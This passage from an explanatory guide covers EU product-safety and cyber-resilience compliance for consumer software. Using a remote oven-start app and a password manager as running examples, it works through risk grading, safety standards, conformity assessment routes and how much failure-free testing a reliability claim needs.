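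Assessors should check severity as carefully as probability. An assessor who reads the grade from the level 4 column is treating every injury from the fire as life-threatening. If only 1 injury in 10 is, the probability of a life-threatening injury falls to 1 in 200,000, and the grade falls to medium. A cautious assessor might still use level 4 for all injuries, since the definition includes harm that "could be fatal" and smoke can kill people in another room. Writing two scenarios would be better. In one, the oven starts at noon in an empty flat, so a fire is less likely to hurt anyone. In the other, it starts at three in the morning while the family is asleep.

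An American recall gives a rough check on the numbers. The Los Angeles Times' *Samsung recalls more than a million electric ranges after fires and injuries* (2024) reports that people and pets could turn on these cookers by bumping into the front knobs. Samsung had received more than 300 reports of this, and the cookers had been involved in about 250 fires and about 40 injuries, eight of which needed medical attention. With more than a million cookers recalled, that is at most about 1 injury for every 25,000 cookers, which is close to the invented 1 in 20,000.

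The individual steps look quite different, however. Samsung's reports suggest an unintended start in about 3 cookers out of 10,000, not 1 in 100, and most of those starts led to a fire. This is probably because few people write to a manufacturer about a burner that came on if they simply turned it off. If harmless starts are missing from the data, the estimated probability of a start is too low and the probability that a start leads to a fire is too high by the same factor, so the errors cancel when the two are multiplied. A firm with poor data on near misses can therefore still use injury records to check its final result.

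The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's recall notice *GoveeLife and Govee Smart Electric Space Heaters Recalled* (2024) is more relevant to software, because it attributes a risk of overheating and fire to the heaters' wireless control features. For about 561,000 heaters in the United States and Canada, the companies received 113 reports of overheating, including seven fires and one minor burn. The injury rate is much lower than in the oven example, though some of the heaters had been on sale for only a short time.

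### Why design comes before warnings

A warning works only if someone notices it, understands it and acts on it in time. The 2019 guidelines note that young children cannot read warnings and that people who use a product every day may come to ignore them. Remote control makes warnings even less effective, because the person who reads the warning is not in the kitchen.

Samsung and LG responded differently to cooker knobs that could be turned on by accident. Samsung offered free knob locks or covers, according to CPSC's *Samsung Recalls Slide In Electric Ranges Due to Fire Hazard*. Owners of cookers with Wi-Fi could also turn on a phone alert that tells them when a burner is on. LG's cookers had been involved in more than 28 fires, according to CPSC's *LG Recalls Electric Ranges Due to Fire Hazard*. The Westwood Minute's *LG Recalls Electric Ranges Due to Fire Hazard* reports that LG offered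 a free warning label. Unlike a label, a knob cover can stop a dog from turning on the cooker. Samsung's phone alert is a useful backup if the owner is awake and somebody can reach the cooker.

Safety engineers usually try measures in this order:

1. **Remove the hazard.** The firm could leave out remote start and offer only remote "off" and temperature readings.
2. **Add a safeguard that works without the user's attention.** The oven accepts a remote start only if someone pressed a button on it within the past few hours, or it discards any command more than 30 seconds old.
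3. **Warn about what remains.** The app tells the user to check that the oven is clear before pressing the button.

If a pop-up prevents half of the unattended starts, the probability of injury falls from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 40,000. This is still in the same band, so a life-threatening injury is still a high risk. If the button on the oven reduces unattended starts from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the probability of injury falls to 1 in 2,000,000, and the risk is low at every level of severity.

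Requiring a button press on the oven only works if the oven itself checks for it. If the app does the checking, the fault that sends the unwanted command may also skip the check. If the oven's maker refuses to add the button, the firm can still put a time limit on commands, if the oven can enforce it, or give up remote start. The firm also needs to check each new measure for hazards, since an automatic shut-off, for example, can leave a chicken half cooked.

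### Judging the risk that remains

The GPSR sets no numerical limit for acceptable risk. Authorities use their grid to decide how urgently to act, so a "low" rating does not mean that a product is "safe" under Article 5. The 2019 guidelines tell manufacturers not to use the method "just to avoid serious risks". They also say that the minimum acceptable risk will probably be much lower for a toy than for a chainsaw, whose users know it is dangerous.

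In one example, a fastening on a drinks container could come loose and choke a child. Even if such a death is extremely unlikely, the authority may still require action because a simple change to the lid would remove the risk. Article 6(2) gives manufacturers some protection, since the availability of a safer alternative is not enough to make a product dangerous. But a firm that rejects a cheap and effective safeguard will find it hard to explain why the remaining risk was the minimum compatible with the product's use, so it should at least record its reasons.

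The number of users also matters, although it does not change the grade in the grid. A probability of 1 in 20,000 means about five injured people over the life of the product if there are 100,000 ovens, but probably none if there are 1,000. The guidelines advise authorities to consider how many people a product reaches when they choose a response, and a firm should do the same.

### Are the probabilities only guesses?

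Many software engineers will object to the first number in the calculation, because code does not wear out. A laboratory can estimate a heating element's failure rate by running a hundred of them until they fail. A program either contains the fault or does not, and if it does, the oven starts every time the right conditions occur. Inspecting the program therefore cannot show that it has, for example, a 1 in 100 chance of starting the oven.

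The objection is largely right, because the grid can give the same grade to two very different risks. A figure of 1 in 100 could mean that a rare combination of settings affects one household in a hundred, at different times. It could also mean a 1 in 100 chance of a fault that starts every oven on the night the clocks change. With 100,000 ovens, the first case leads to about five injuries over several years. The second will probably never happen, but if it does, it injures about 500 people in one night. Both cases average about five injuries. Any sensible firm would work harder to prevent the second, so the analysis should include a separate scenario in which all copies of the software fail together.

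Human judgement also affects the result. *Safety Gate*, by Germany's federal institute for occupational safety and health (BAuA), calls the risk assessment of products "a subjective process" and advises authorities to document it well. The European Commission's 2019 guidelines call a scenario with a single overall probability a "guesstimate" and recommend dividing it into several steps, because evidence can support some of them. For the oven, fire statistics and a survey of kitchens can help estimate the probabilities of the second and third steps even if the first remains uncertain.

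Another approach, familiar from medical-device software, is to assume that the fault will happen instead of estimating its probability. The probability of the first step then becomes 1, and the probability of injury rises to 1 in 200. At that probability, a severe or life-threatening injury is now graded as a serious risk. The assumption is probably too pessimistic as a forecast, but it is a useful test of the design because the firm can no longer lower the grade by expressing confidence in its code. It has to show that something outside the faulty code, such as the button on the oven, would stop the accident.

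Assessors who dislike exact figures can use the regulation's verbal bands, from "very frequent" to "extremely rare". Each band stands for a numerical range, so the words make the uncertainty less obvious but don't remove it. It helps more to have several people with different expertise challenge the estimates. The 2019 guidelines suggest a group of about three to five, and recommend assuming "reasonable worst cases" without being pessimistic about every step. They also warn that a lack of reported accidents is not evidence of low risk. For a new app, it may only mean that few people have used it yet.

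Article 2(5) of the GPSR requires taking "due account" of the precautionary principle. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, the principle provides a basis for protective measures when the science is insufficient or uncertain but a preliminary objective evaluation gives reasonable grounds for concern. Authorities could already rely on it under the old directive. The Commission now expects businesses to consider it too, both when they analyse risks and when they choose safeguards. The Commission's guidelines describe the duty more broadly, as foreseeing dangers as far as possible.

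The principle requires more than a vague worry before it applies, but it does not require proof that an accident is impossible. Suppose three people testing the oven app report that the oven came on by itself, and the developers still cannot reproduce the problem after two weeks. The firm does not know the probability, but it has three reports of the same hazard, which could cause a fire. The cautious decision is to release the app without remote start and add the function once the developers have found the cause.

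## Using standards and choosing a conformity assessment route

Only some technical standards give a product the presumption of conformity. Under the CRA, following such a standard can also determine whether a company may assess its own product or must pay an outside body to do it. Most standards that a software team comes across have neither effect.

### How a standard gains legal effect

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/901* (2026) contains a list of the standards that support the GPSR, and its preamble records how the newest entries got there. The standard for children's high chairs went through five steps:

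1. In 2013 the Commission laid down the safety requirements that standards for certain children's seats had to meet.
2. In July 2014 it asked CEN, CENELEC and ETSI to draft the standards.
3. CEN wrote the high-chair standard, EN 14988, and revised it again in 2024.
4. The Commission and CEN checked the revision against the request.
5. On 27 April 2026 the Commission published a reference to the revision in the Official Journal.

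Only the fifth step creates a presumption of conformity, and it does so from the day of publication. The 2024 revision therefore had no legal effect until April 2026, even for companies that followed it as soon as it came out. The previous version keeps its legal effect until 27 October 2027, so manufacturers have eighteen months to switch. The Official Journal prints only the number and title of a standard, so companies normally have to buy the text from a national standards body.

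Sometimes only part of a standard gives a presumption of conformity. The list includes EN IEC 62368-1, a standard on the safety of audio, video and computer equipment, but the Commission's reference covers only two clauses about loud sound. The Commission can also attach conditions. When it published references to the EN 18031 standards on the security of radio equipment in January 2025, it withheld the presumption from any device, such as an oven with Wi-Fi, that lets users go without a password.

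A product that follows a listed standard is presumed safe, but under Article 7(3) of the GPSR, an authority can still act against it if there is evidence that it is dangerous.

### What the GPSR list offers software

The April 2026 list has 76 entries. Twenty concern gymnastic and training equipment, and most of the others concern bicycles, children's furniture, window blinds, lighters and inflatable water toys. None covers standalone software, such as apps, games or chatbots.

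The two clauses on loud sound come closest to covering software. The developer of a music app could use them as a guide to safe listening levels, but they are meant for equipment. Someone writing a diving app might similarly get ideas from a 2000 standard on divers' depth gauges.

Where no listed European standard exists, a product can still gain the presumption under Article 7(1)(b) if it meets the health and safety requirements in the national law of the country where it is sold. The presumption covers only the risks those requirements address. This route is of little practical use for software. The oven-app firm would have to find a national law on its particular risk, and the presumption would hold only in that country.

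The firm therefore has to show for itself that the product is safe, and Article 8 of the GPSR lists what an assessor must take into account when no presumption applies. The examples in the right-hand column are illustrations and do not come from the law.

| Article 8(1) | What a software firm might use |
|---|---|
| (a) Other European standards | EN 301 549 on accessible technology, whose limits on flashing content help a game developer reduce the risk of seizures |
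| (b) International standards | IEC 62304, IEC 82304-1 and IEC 61508 |
| (c) International agreements | Rarely anything for an app |
| (d) Voluntary certification and similar outside assessment | An auditor's certificate for the firm's development process |
| (e) Commission recommendations or guidelines on safety assessment | The 2025 guidelines on the GPSR |
| (f) National standards of the country of sale | A national standard on remote-controlled appliances, if there is one |
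| (g) The state of the art, including scientific opinion | Time limits on remote commands, if similar products commonly have them |
| (h) Codes of good practice in the sector | An industry code on safety in children's games |
| (i) Reasonable consumer expectations | When the app shows "off", the oven is off |
| (j) Safety requirements that the Commission has set for future standards | Useful if the Commission ever asks for a standard on consumer software |

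The European Union did not rank these elements, and none of them gives a presumption of conformity in ordinary times. During a declared internal market emergency, member states may have to accept other European, international or national standards as a basis for that presumption, but only for goods the EU has designated as relevant to the crisis.

The European Commission's guidelines call for a full assessment of any risk that a listed standard does not cover. If two sources conflict, such as a lenient industry code and a strict international standard, the firm should record which one it followed and why.

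### Borrowing from life-cycle standards

Entry (b) in the table is probably the most useful for a software team. Three international standards describe how to develop software whose failure could hurt someone. They were written for medical devices, health software and industrial control systems, so the developer of an ordinary consumer app can only use them by analogy.

IEC 62304 covers the life cycle of medical-device software. It sorts software into three safety classes, and a 2015 amendment takes account of safeguards outside the software:

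- **Class A:** the software cannot contribute to a hazardous situation, or outside safeguards keep the risk acceptable.
- **Class B:** an unacceptable risk remains, but the possible harm is a non-serious injury.
- **Class C:** an unacceptable risk remains, and the possible harm is death or serious injury.

The class determines how much work the standard requires. Software in all three classes needs a development plan, written requirements, system tests, version control and a procedure for dealing with reported problems. Class B adds a documented architecture and checks on individual software units. Class C adds a detailed design for each unit.

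An error in the oven app could contribute to a fatal fire, so by analogy the app belongs in class C. If the oven accepts a remote start only after someone has pressed a button on the oven to allow it, this hazard no longer puts the app in class C. The firm would still have to consider other hazards, such as the app showing "off" while the oven is hot. For a company with eight employees, having less paperwork is another reason to favour the button.

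IEC 62304 also covers third-party code, which it calls "software of unknown provenance". The manufacturer records which version of a library it uses and what it needs the library to do. For class B and C software, it also checks the supplier's published list of known faults. This check might have caught the error in the scheduling library that mixes up summer and winter time.

IEC 82304-1 covers health software that is sold as a standalone product and runs on ordinary phones and computers. This includes programs for maintaining or improving a person's health, so a meditation app could plausibly be covered without being a medical device. The standard refers developers to IEC 62304 for the programming work and adds requirements for defining the intended use, confirming that the finished product meets users' needs, and writing the instructions.

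IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic and programmable systems that perform safety functions, such as an emergency shutdown in a chemical plant. It has four safety integrity levels. A rarely needed function at level 1 fails between once in 10 and once in 100 times it is needed, and one at level 4 fails between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 times. The button on the oven was assumed to cut unattended starts from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, so it would fail once in every 100 times it was needed, which is at the demanding end of level 1.

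The part of IEC 61508 on software treats software faults as systematic failures, which recur whenever the same conditions recur. It recommends stricter development and testing techniques at higher safety integrity levels, rather than calculating a failure rate for code. A firm that doubts its estimate of how often its code will fail can likewise decide how rigorous its work should be based on the harm a failure could cause.

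The oven's maker will more likely start from EN 60335-1, the general safety standard for household appliances, which has its own requirements for software in protective circuits. The app firm should ask which of the oven's protections depend on such software and whether they still work when someone starts the oven remotely.

The life-cycle standards do not define how much remaining risk is acceptable. IEC 62304, for example, relies on a separate risk-management standard, ISO 14971. A firm may follow only some chapters of a standard, but Article 9(2) of the GPSR then requires it to identify them. An authority learns little from the statement "developed in line with IEC 62304" if the firm adopted only the chapter on version control.

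### Two systems: the GPSR and the CRA

Under the GPSR, nobody outside the company has to approve a product before release, and there is no certificate. A manufacturer may add the CE mark only to products that harmonisation law requires to carry it.

The CRA requires a conformity assessment for every product it covers, which the manufacturer can often do itself. From 11 December 2027, the manufacturer must also sign an EU declaration of conformity, by which it assumes responsibility for the product's compliance, and apply the CE mark before placing the product on the market. For software, the mark may appear on the declaration or on the website that accompanies the software. If it is on the website, consumers must be able to find it easily and directly.

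The oven app's CE mark will cover only cybersecurity, so the firm should not advertise it as proof that remote heating is safe.

### CRA classes and assessment routes

The CRA divides products into four groups. Most belong to the default group, which has no list. Annex III lists "important" products in two classes, and Annex IV lists "critical" ones.

A product's core functionality determines its group. The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2025/2392 applies this test in its technical descriptions of the listed categories. Under Article 7 of the CRA, a product does not become an important product merely because it contains an important component. For example, a shopping app with a built-in browser is not classified as a browser.

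The manufacturer can then choose from up to four routes. The European Union's *Annex VIII Conformity assessment procedures* describes the first three, which are labelled with letters from the EU's common set of assessment modules.

Under **self-assessment (module A)**, the manufacturer prepares the technical documentation, ensures that its product and processes meet the requirements, and signs the declaration on its sole responsibility, without an outside body examining the product beforehand. It keeps the documentation and the declaration for ten years or for the support period, whichever is longer.

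**Type examination (modules B and C).** A notified body, an independent assessor approved by a member state, examines the product's documentation and samples of its critical parts, and carries out or commissions tests. If the product passes, the body issues a certificate, and the manufacturer must then ensure that the products it supplies match the approved type. If the product fails, the body must give detailed reasons.

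The body later audits how the manufacturer handles vulnerabilities. The manufacturer must also report every change that may affect compliance and get additional approval for it. A new method of encryption would probably count as such a change, though a new colour scheme normally would not. For software with frequent releases, reporting changes and getting them approved could become the most burdensome part of the route.

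Under full quality assurance (module H), a notified body assesses and monitors the manufacturer's quality system for design, development, testing and vulnerability handling. This route is better suited to companies with many products or frequent updates, but they need a mature quality system first. The notified body's identification number appears after the CE mark.

**Certification.** A manufacturer can use a European cybersecurity certificate if the European Commission has specified that its scheme is suitable. In its timeline, the Commission planned a delegated act on the presumption of conformity for the last quarter of 2026. This act probably concerns such schemes.

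Modules B and C were designed for factories, where a production line can drift from the approved design. Software has almost no production in this sense. But recital 92, which appears with the EU's *Article 32 Conformity assessment procedures for products with digital elements* (2024), classes compiling, building, packaging and making a program available for download as production. A developer with an approved design must therefore still show that the file in the app store came from the approved code.

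The table shows when a missing standard forces an outside assessment.

| Group | Examples | Harmonised standards cover all the requirements, and the manufacturer applies them in full | A standard is missing, has no reference in the Official Journal, or is applied only in part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Oven app, mobile game | Self-assessment | Self-assessment |
| Important, class I | Password manager, browser, VPN, antivirus program, baby monitor | Self-assessment | Type examination or full quality assurance for the requirements concerned |
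| Important, class II | Firewall | Type examination, full quality assurance or certification | The same |
| Critical | Smartcard, smart meter gateway | Certification if the Commission has made it mandatory; otherwise as for class II | The same |
| Important and open source | Open-source password manager | Self-assessment, if the technical documentation is public | The same |

Manufacturers in the default group may choose a stricter route. In class I, manufacturers can replace a harmonised standard with either a certificate of at least the "substantial" level of assurance or common specifications, which are technical requirements that the Commission adopts. In class II, they need an outside body even if they fully comply with a standard.

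Class I also includes some products that a software company might add later. If the game studio's plush dragon connects to the internet and talks to children, it is an important product. So is a wristband that the meditation company sells to track its users' health, unless it is a medical device.

### Where the CRA standards stand

The European Commission wrote in its request for CRA standards that the presumption of conformity is "particularly relevant" for Annex III products, and the table shows why. If the standard for a class I product is late, the manufacturer needs an outside assessment that it might otherwise have avoided.

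The Commission made the request in February 2025. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Cyber Resilience Act*, the three standards organisations accepted it on 3 April and agreed to deliver the standards at least one year before the CRA applies. Horizontal standards set out principles and methods for all kinds of products, while vertical standards each cover one category, such as browsers. The Commission requested 26 vertical standards, which the organisations are preparing as 31 documents, according to the CRA Guide, a website that draws on the Commission's answers to common questions.

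By December 2026 the organisations had published two horizontal standards. EN 40000-1-1 defines the vocabulary, and EN 40000-1-2 sets out principles for managing cybersecurity from a product's design to the end of its life. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* announced their publication on 18 November and described them as a tool for organising a company's processes in an "auditable way". More than 30 standards are planned in all.

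ETSI submitted 17 vertical drafts for approval in August. Poireault (2026) reports in *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* that they cover products such as operating systems, browsers, password managers, smart home devices, toys and wearables. Several require secure default settings, modern cryptography and a software bill of materials. ETSI sent them to 41 member organisations for comment and intends them to become harmonised standards.

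| Standard | Subject | Status in early December 2026 | Reference in the Official Journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 40000-1-1 | Vocabulary | Published | None found |
| EN 40000-1-2 | Principles and risk management | Published | None found, and none planned |
| EN 40000-1-3 | Vulnerability handling | In preparation | Expected |
| EN 40000-1-4 | Technical security measures | In preparation | Not currently expected |
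| ETSI's 17 drafts | Individual product categories | In the approval process | Intended |

No CRA standard therefore seems to give a presumption of conformity yet. The expectations for the EN 40000 series in the last column come from *Current status of standardisation for the Cyber Resilience Act*, an article by the compliance-software company IBF Solutions, based on a webinar series by CEN and CENELEC. If these expectations are right, the first CRA standard with practical content may never have the legal effect that many buyers will assume it has. Companies can still use it to organise their work, and the article advises them to treat such standards as key documents even without a reference.

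The timetable has also slipped. The vertical standards were due by 30 October 2026, but IBF Solutions reports that a Commission decision of 10 November extended the deadline by three months, to the end of January 2027. In an earlier draft of the change, the European Commission cited "procedural and technical complexities". Even if the organisations meet the new date, they will fall about seven weeks short of their own target of a full year before 11 December 2027. Before that date, the Commission must also assess each text and publish its reference, and manufacturers must apply it.

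The original deadline for the horizontal standard on technical measures was 30 October 2027, six weeks before the main duties begin, so a developer who waits for the standard before designing a product will start too late.

Article 27 of the CRA allows the Commission to fill such gaps by adopting common specifications. It may do so if the standards organisations refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something that does not comply with the request, provided that no suitable reference is expected within a reasonable period. A product that follows the specifications gains the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a harmonised standard. But if the Commission extends a deadline, it must wait longer before it can use delay as a reason to adopt specifications.

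### Two products, two routes

#### A password manager

Suppose a company with twelve employees plans to release a new password manager in January 2028. The product's core function is to store passwords, so it belongs to class I.

The company must meet two sets of requirements in Annex I of the CRA. Part I covers the product itself, including access control, encryption and secure default settings. Part II covers handling vulnerabilities after release. IBF Solutions notes that the ETSI drafts focus on Part I, while EN 40000-1-3 deals with vulnerability handling. A company that wants to assess its own product will therefore probably need both standards.

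| Situation at release | Route |
|---|---|
| Both standards have references and together cover all the requirements, and the company follows them in full | Self-assessment |
| Only the ETSI standard has a reference | Outside assessment of vulnerability handling |
| Both have references, but the company protects stored data with a method that the ETSI standard does not allow | Outside assessment of the requirement concerned |
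| Neither has a reference | Outside assessment of all the requirements |
| The product is open source and its technical documentation is public | Self-assessment in every case |

In the second and third rows, the outside assessment is narrower because Article 32(2) requires it only "with regard to those essential cybersecurity requirements" that the standards do not cover or that the manufacturer has not met by applying them. A notified body may still need to look at more of the product, since it cannot judge the encryption without knowing where the program keeps its keys.

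The company does not control when references appear, so it should prepare for both outcomes. It can design the product around the ETSI draft now, list every point where the design departs from it, and approach a notified body in early 2027. Most of the evidence will be useful on either route. If the company waits until autumn and the reference has still not appeared, it may have to compete with other makers of password managers for an assessor.

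There may not be many assessors. The CRA's rules on notified bodies have applied since June 2026, and member states must "strive to ensure" that enough of these assessors exist by 11 December 2026. Member states only have to try, so a company cannot rely on finding an assessor with free capacity. Assessors must reduce their fees for small companies in proportion to those companies' needs, but the CRA sets no maximum price.

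The open-source route is attractive to a small company, but the company must make the technical documentation public when the product reaches the market, as well as publish the code under an open licence. The security requirements are the same on every route. Public documentation allows outsiders to carry out the examination that a notified body would otherwise do, although nobody is obliged to.

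#### The oven app

The oven app is not in any of the listed categories. Annex III includes smart home products with security functions, such as door locks and alarm systems, but turning on an oven is not a security function in that sense, so the firm can use self-assessment whether or not any standard exists.

The firm's work is still harder without a standard, because the firm has no presumption of conformity and must show that the app meets each requirement. For example, Annex I requires protection against unauthorised changes to commands. The firm could have its server sign each command, so that the oven can reject any that came from elsewhere or were altered on the way. The time limit from the risk analysis also helps, because it stops an attacker from recording a valid "on" command and reusing it an hour later.

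The firm uses the GPSR to assess the risk that a coding error could cause a fire. No listed standard applies, so it combines its risk analysis with suitable sources from Article 8, such as parts of IEC 62304. One set of tests can support both assessments, since either an attack or a poor connection can delay a command.

The firm has to repeat the classification if the app's purpose changes. Adding a button that unlocks the front door would probably not change the core function of an oven app. If the firm redesigns the app to control locks and alarms, with oven control as an extra, the app will probably be a class I product. The firm would then need to apply suitable harmonised standards or use an outside assessor.

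### Delay, paywalls and reform

The high-chair standard and the CRA timetable both illustrate the most common complaint about European standards, that they take too long. This affects software companies more than furniture makers, because an app may have fifty releases in two years while a high chair changes little. Defenders of the system can answer that the slow steps have a purpose. Public comment lets small companies and consumer groups find mistakes, and the Commission's check matters because a faulty standard would give dangerous products a legal advantage.

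Another complaint is about price. DIN, the German standards body, offered the draft of EN 40000-1-2, *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements* (2025), from €149.80. A firm with eight employees can afford one such document, but a standard usually refers to others, and the firm may have to buy several before it knows which it needs. ETSI's drafts, by contrast, are free to download.

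In March 2024, the Court of Justice held in *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that there was an overriding public interest in letting people read them. Two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021. The Court of Justice overturned that judgment.

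The ruling concerned access to documents that the Commission holds. The Court did not decide that standards have no copyright, and it did not order the standards bodies to publish everything free of charge. Its reasoning probably extends to the standards on the GPSR list, which also have legal effects through the Official Journal. That reasoning helps much less with EN 40000-1-2 if the Commission never publishes a reference to it. A small developer might then have to pay for the text that explains the basic approach to CRA compliance.

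Standards bodies object to free access because sales help fund their work. Without this income, they would need more public money or higher contributions from members, and large companies could gain influence by paying more. Critics reply that people should not have to buy a text to learn how to benefit from a law. Their argument is strongest for class I products under the CRA, because a company without access to the right standard may need an outside assessor.

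In 2026 the Commission proposed a new Standardisation Regulation to replace the 2012 one, separately from its work on the European Product Act. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) lists the reasons for the reform, including uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards, problems of access, and poor adaptation to fast-moving technologies, "particularly software". The article welcomes the proposal. It comes from OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software and open standards.

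The reform's main subjects include common specifications, designated standards organisations, a Chief Standardisation Officer and better access to standards. Supporters of common specifications see them as a remedy when the usual process fails, since companies would no longer depend entirely on committees that miss their deadlines. The main objection is that officials may write technical rules without enough engineering knowledge, or rules that differ from international standards and force companies to build a separate European version. The CRA limits this risk by allowing common specifications only as a fallback and requiring the Commission to repeal them once it publishes a reference to a harmonised standard that covers the same requirements. The GPSR has no equivalent mechanism, so the Commission could not use common specifications to create a presumption of conformity under it, even if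 there were a serious gap in standards for consumer software.

Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the proposal. The maker of a password manager should therefore plan its 2028 release under the current rules and include the cost of a notified body in its budget.

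## Testing and verifying that the software is safe

The maker of a high chair can look up the tests in EN 14988. The European Commission's guidelines point out that European standards set out testing methods along with technical requirements, so a product that no listed standard covers, such as the oven app, also lacks an official test. Where a product's risks call for it, the technical documentation must include the outcome of any test reports, whether the manufacturer did the testing or paid someone else to do it. But the GPSR does not name a test for software, a minimum number of trials or a pass mark, so the firm has to choose these and be ready to defend them.

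### Verification and validation

Verification checks whether the developers built the software as specified, while validation checks whether the product is safe when people use it. For example, a specification might require an oven's app to show "off" as soon as the server accepts the "off" command. Software that does this passes every test against the specification, but if the oven loses its Wi-Fi connection before the command reaches it, the owner sees "off" while the oven stays at 250 °C.

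Software that met its requirements has contributed to aviation accidents. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) describes an Airbus A320 that overran the runway in Warsaw in 1993. Its spoilers and reverse thrust came on late because the requirements allowed them only when both main landing-gear legs registered the aircraft's weight. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the software also met its requirements, which called for full nose-down trim after a sensor failed. More tests against the specification would not have revealed the problem in either case.

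### Random and systematic failure

A relay in the oven can fail at random. Its contacts wear, and two identical relays will fail at different times. Software failures are systematic, so only the timing of the conditions that trigger them is random. Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper, that the outside world supplies a program's inputs in an unpredictable order. Software failures can be analysed statistically only because of this unpredictability.

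Sending the same command to a thousand identical ovens tests the relays well but the code very poorly. Testers also cannot assume that software that works under harsh conditions is safe under mild ones. A shelf that holds 50 kg will hold 20 kg, but a program that handles 250 °C correctly may still fail at 180 °C. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, identify this lack of continuity as a main reason why engineers cannot build a safety margin into software as they do into a bridge.

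### What each method can find

Testing starts from the list of hazards. For every hazard, the firm writes a requirement that the software can clearly pass or fail, such as "the oven rejects any start command more than 30 seconds old", and links it to at least one test. These links make it easy to spot a listed hazard that has no test. They cannot reveal a hazard that nobody listed, and they go out of date when developers change the code. *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues, 2017) found that research tools for maintaining such links had not really reached industry. A firm with eight employees can manage with a spreadsheet if someone checks it before every release.

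Errors are more likely near limits, so for a 30-second limit, commands 29 and 31 seconds old make better tests than commands 10 and 300 seconds old. Faults also cluster. Daniels and Tudor cite a study of a numerical library in which about 80% of the components had no defects. If testers find one fault in the code that schedules commands, they should look for more there.

In a code review, a colleague reads the program. In static analysis, a tool examines the code without running it. Both can find faults on paths that the tests never reach, such as a missing response to a server error. Neither is good at finding a wrong requirement or a fault that arises only between the phone, the server and the oven. Arzt, Schreiber and Appelt (2024) note in *Position*, a paper on security research under the CRA, that scanners often examine one component at a time and rely on a security model unconnected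 to the product's own risk analysis. Someone still has to work out whether a problem reported in the server code could make the oven heat unsafely.

The most rigorous form of static analysis is a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini identified two problems with such proofs. The proof may contain an error, and it applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones. Better tools have reduced the first problem, but no tool can prove that the description's assumptions about users are true, such as the assumption that a person who presses the oven's button has also looked inside.

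Daniels and Tudor report a 2018 blind trial in which three people looked for 48 errors planted in automotive software. One used human review, one used a commercial tool and one used a tool made by Tudor's own company. All three found every planted error, so the trial is better evidence about speed than about thoroughness. Tudor's tool was 60–80% faster, in one case cutting the work from 52 hours to 10, and it also found a 49th error that nobody had planted.

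In fault injection, testers cause failures on purpose. For example, they restart the server halfway through a command, deliver a message twice, or cut the connection just after the user taps "off". The method suits a risk analysis that cautiously assumes the fault will happen, because it shows whether the remaining safeguards prevent the accident. It covers only the faults that somebody thought to inject.

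Simulators are fast, but they may not reproduce problems caused by a phone's battery saver, wet fingers on the touchscreen or older oven firmware. Tests on real phones and ovens can find these problems. No small firm can buy every combination, so it should choose the models most common among its users and add a few old and cheap ones.

Manufacturers need to test warnings with people from outside the firm. Watching how these people respond to a warning while they are busy with a task is much more useful than asking them whether it is clear. Such a test can reveal that people misread an icon or dismiss a pop-up without reading it. It reveals little about how they will respond after seeing the pop-up many times, and people tend to be more careful when they know someone is watching.

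Security testers try to break into a product, for example by using a stolen password or replaying a recorded command. A successful break-in proves that the product has a weakness, but the product may still have one if the testers fail, since other testers or more time might have revealed it.

A field trial comes closest to real use, and it may show that households keep baking trays in the oven or share one account among five people. But volunteers may be more careful than later customers, and a trial in a few hundred homes is unlikely to produce a rare accident. A public beta test probably counts as placing the app on the market, so the risk analysis has to come first. The trial should also start small. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a method called "confidence bootstrapping", in which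 a company deploys self-driving vehicles in stages and uses evidence of safe operation from each stage to tighten its predictions.

### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose the software fails in a proportion p of its uses, and the result of each trial is independent of the others. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants the largest p at which a clean run would still happen one time in twenty:

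(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

The "rule of three" states that after n trials without failure, the 95% upper bound on the probability of failure is 3/n, because a higher probability would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. A field trial with 12,000 uses and no failures therefore supports a bound of 1 in 4,000. Daniels and Tudor reproduce a table from IEC 61508 that uses the same arithmetic. At 95% confidence, a rarely needed safety function must work 300 times without failure to support integrity level 1, and 300,000 times to support level 4.

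Showing that software fails at most once in a million uses takes about 3 million trials without a failure. One oven that accepts a test command every ten seconds would need 347 days of nonstop testing. Even after passing these tests, a product that people use 10 million times a month could fail about ten times a month, if it fails once in a million uses. If each failure is an unattended start and 1 in 200 of these injures someone, as in the risk analysis, there would be roughly one injury every 20 months. The true failure rate may be much lower than one in a million, but 3 million trials are too few to show that.

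With one failure in n trials, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs 4.7 million trials instead of 3 million. After fixing the fault, the tester can keep the failure and the earlier successes in the count and assume that the fix has not made the software more reliable. This is more conservative than starting again from zero, as Littlewood and Wright showed in a 1997 result cited in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025).

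The button also reduces the amount of testing the oven firm needs. Suppose a household sends 1,000 remote commands over the oven's life, and treat each command as one chance of an unwanted start. To reduce the lifetime risk of an unattended start to 1 in 10,000 through the app alone, the firm needs a failure rate of 1 in 10 million per command, which takes 30 million failure-free trials to demonstrate. With the button, the app's lifetime risk of an unwanted start can be 1 in 100, which takes 300,000 such trials, and the button's check has to stop 99 of every 100 unwanted commands, which takes 300.

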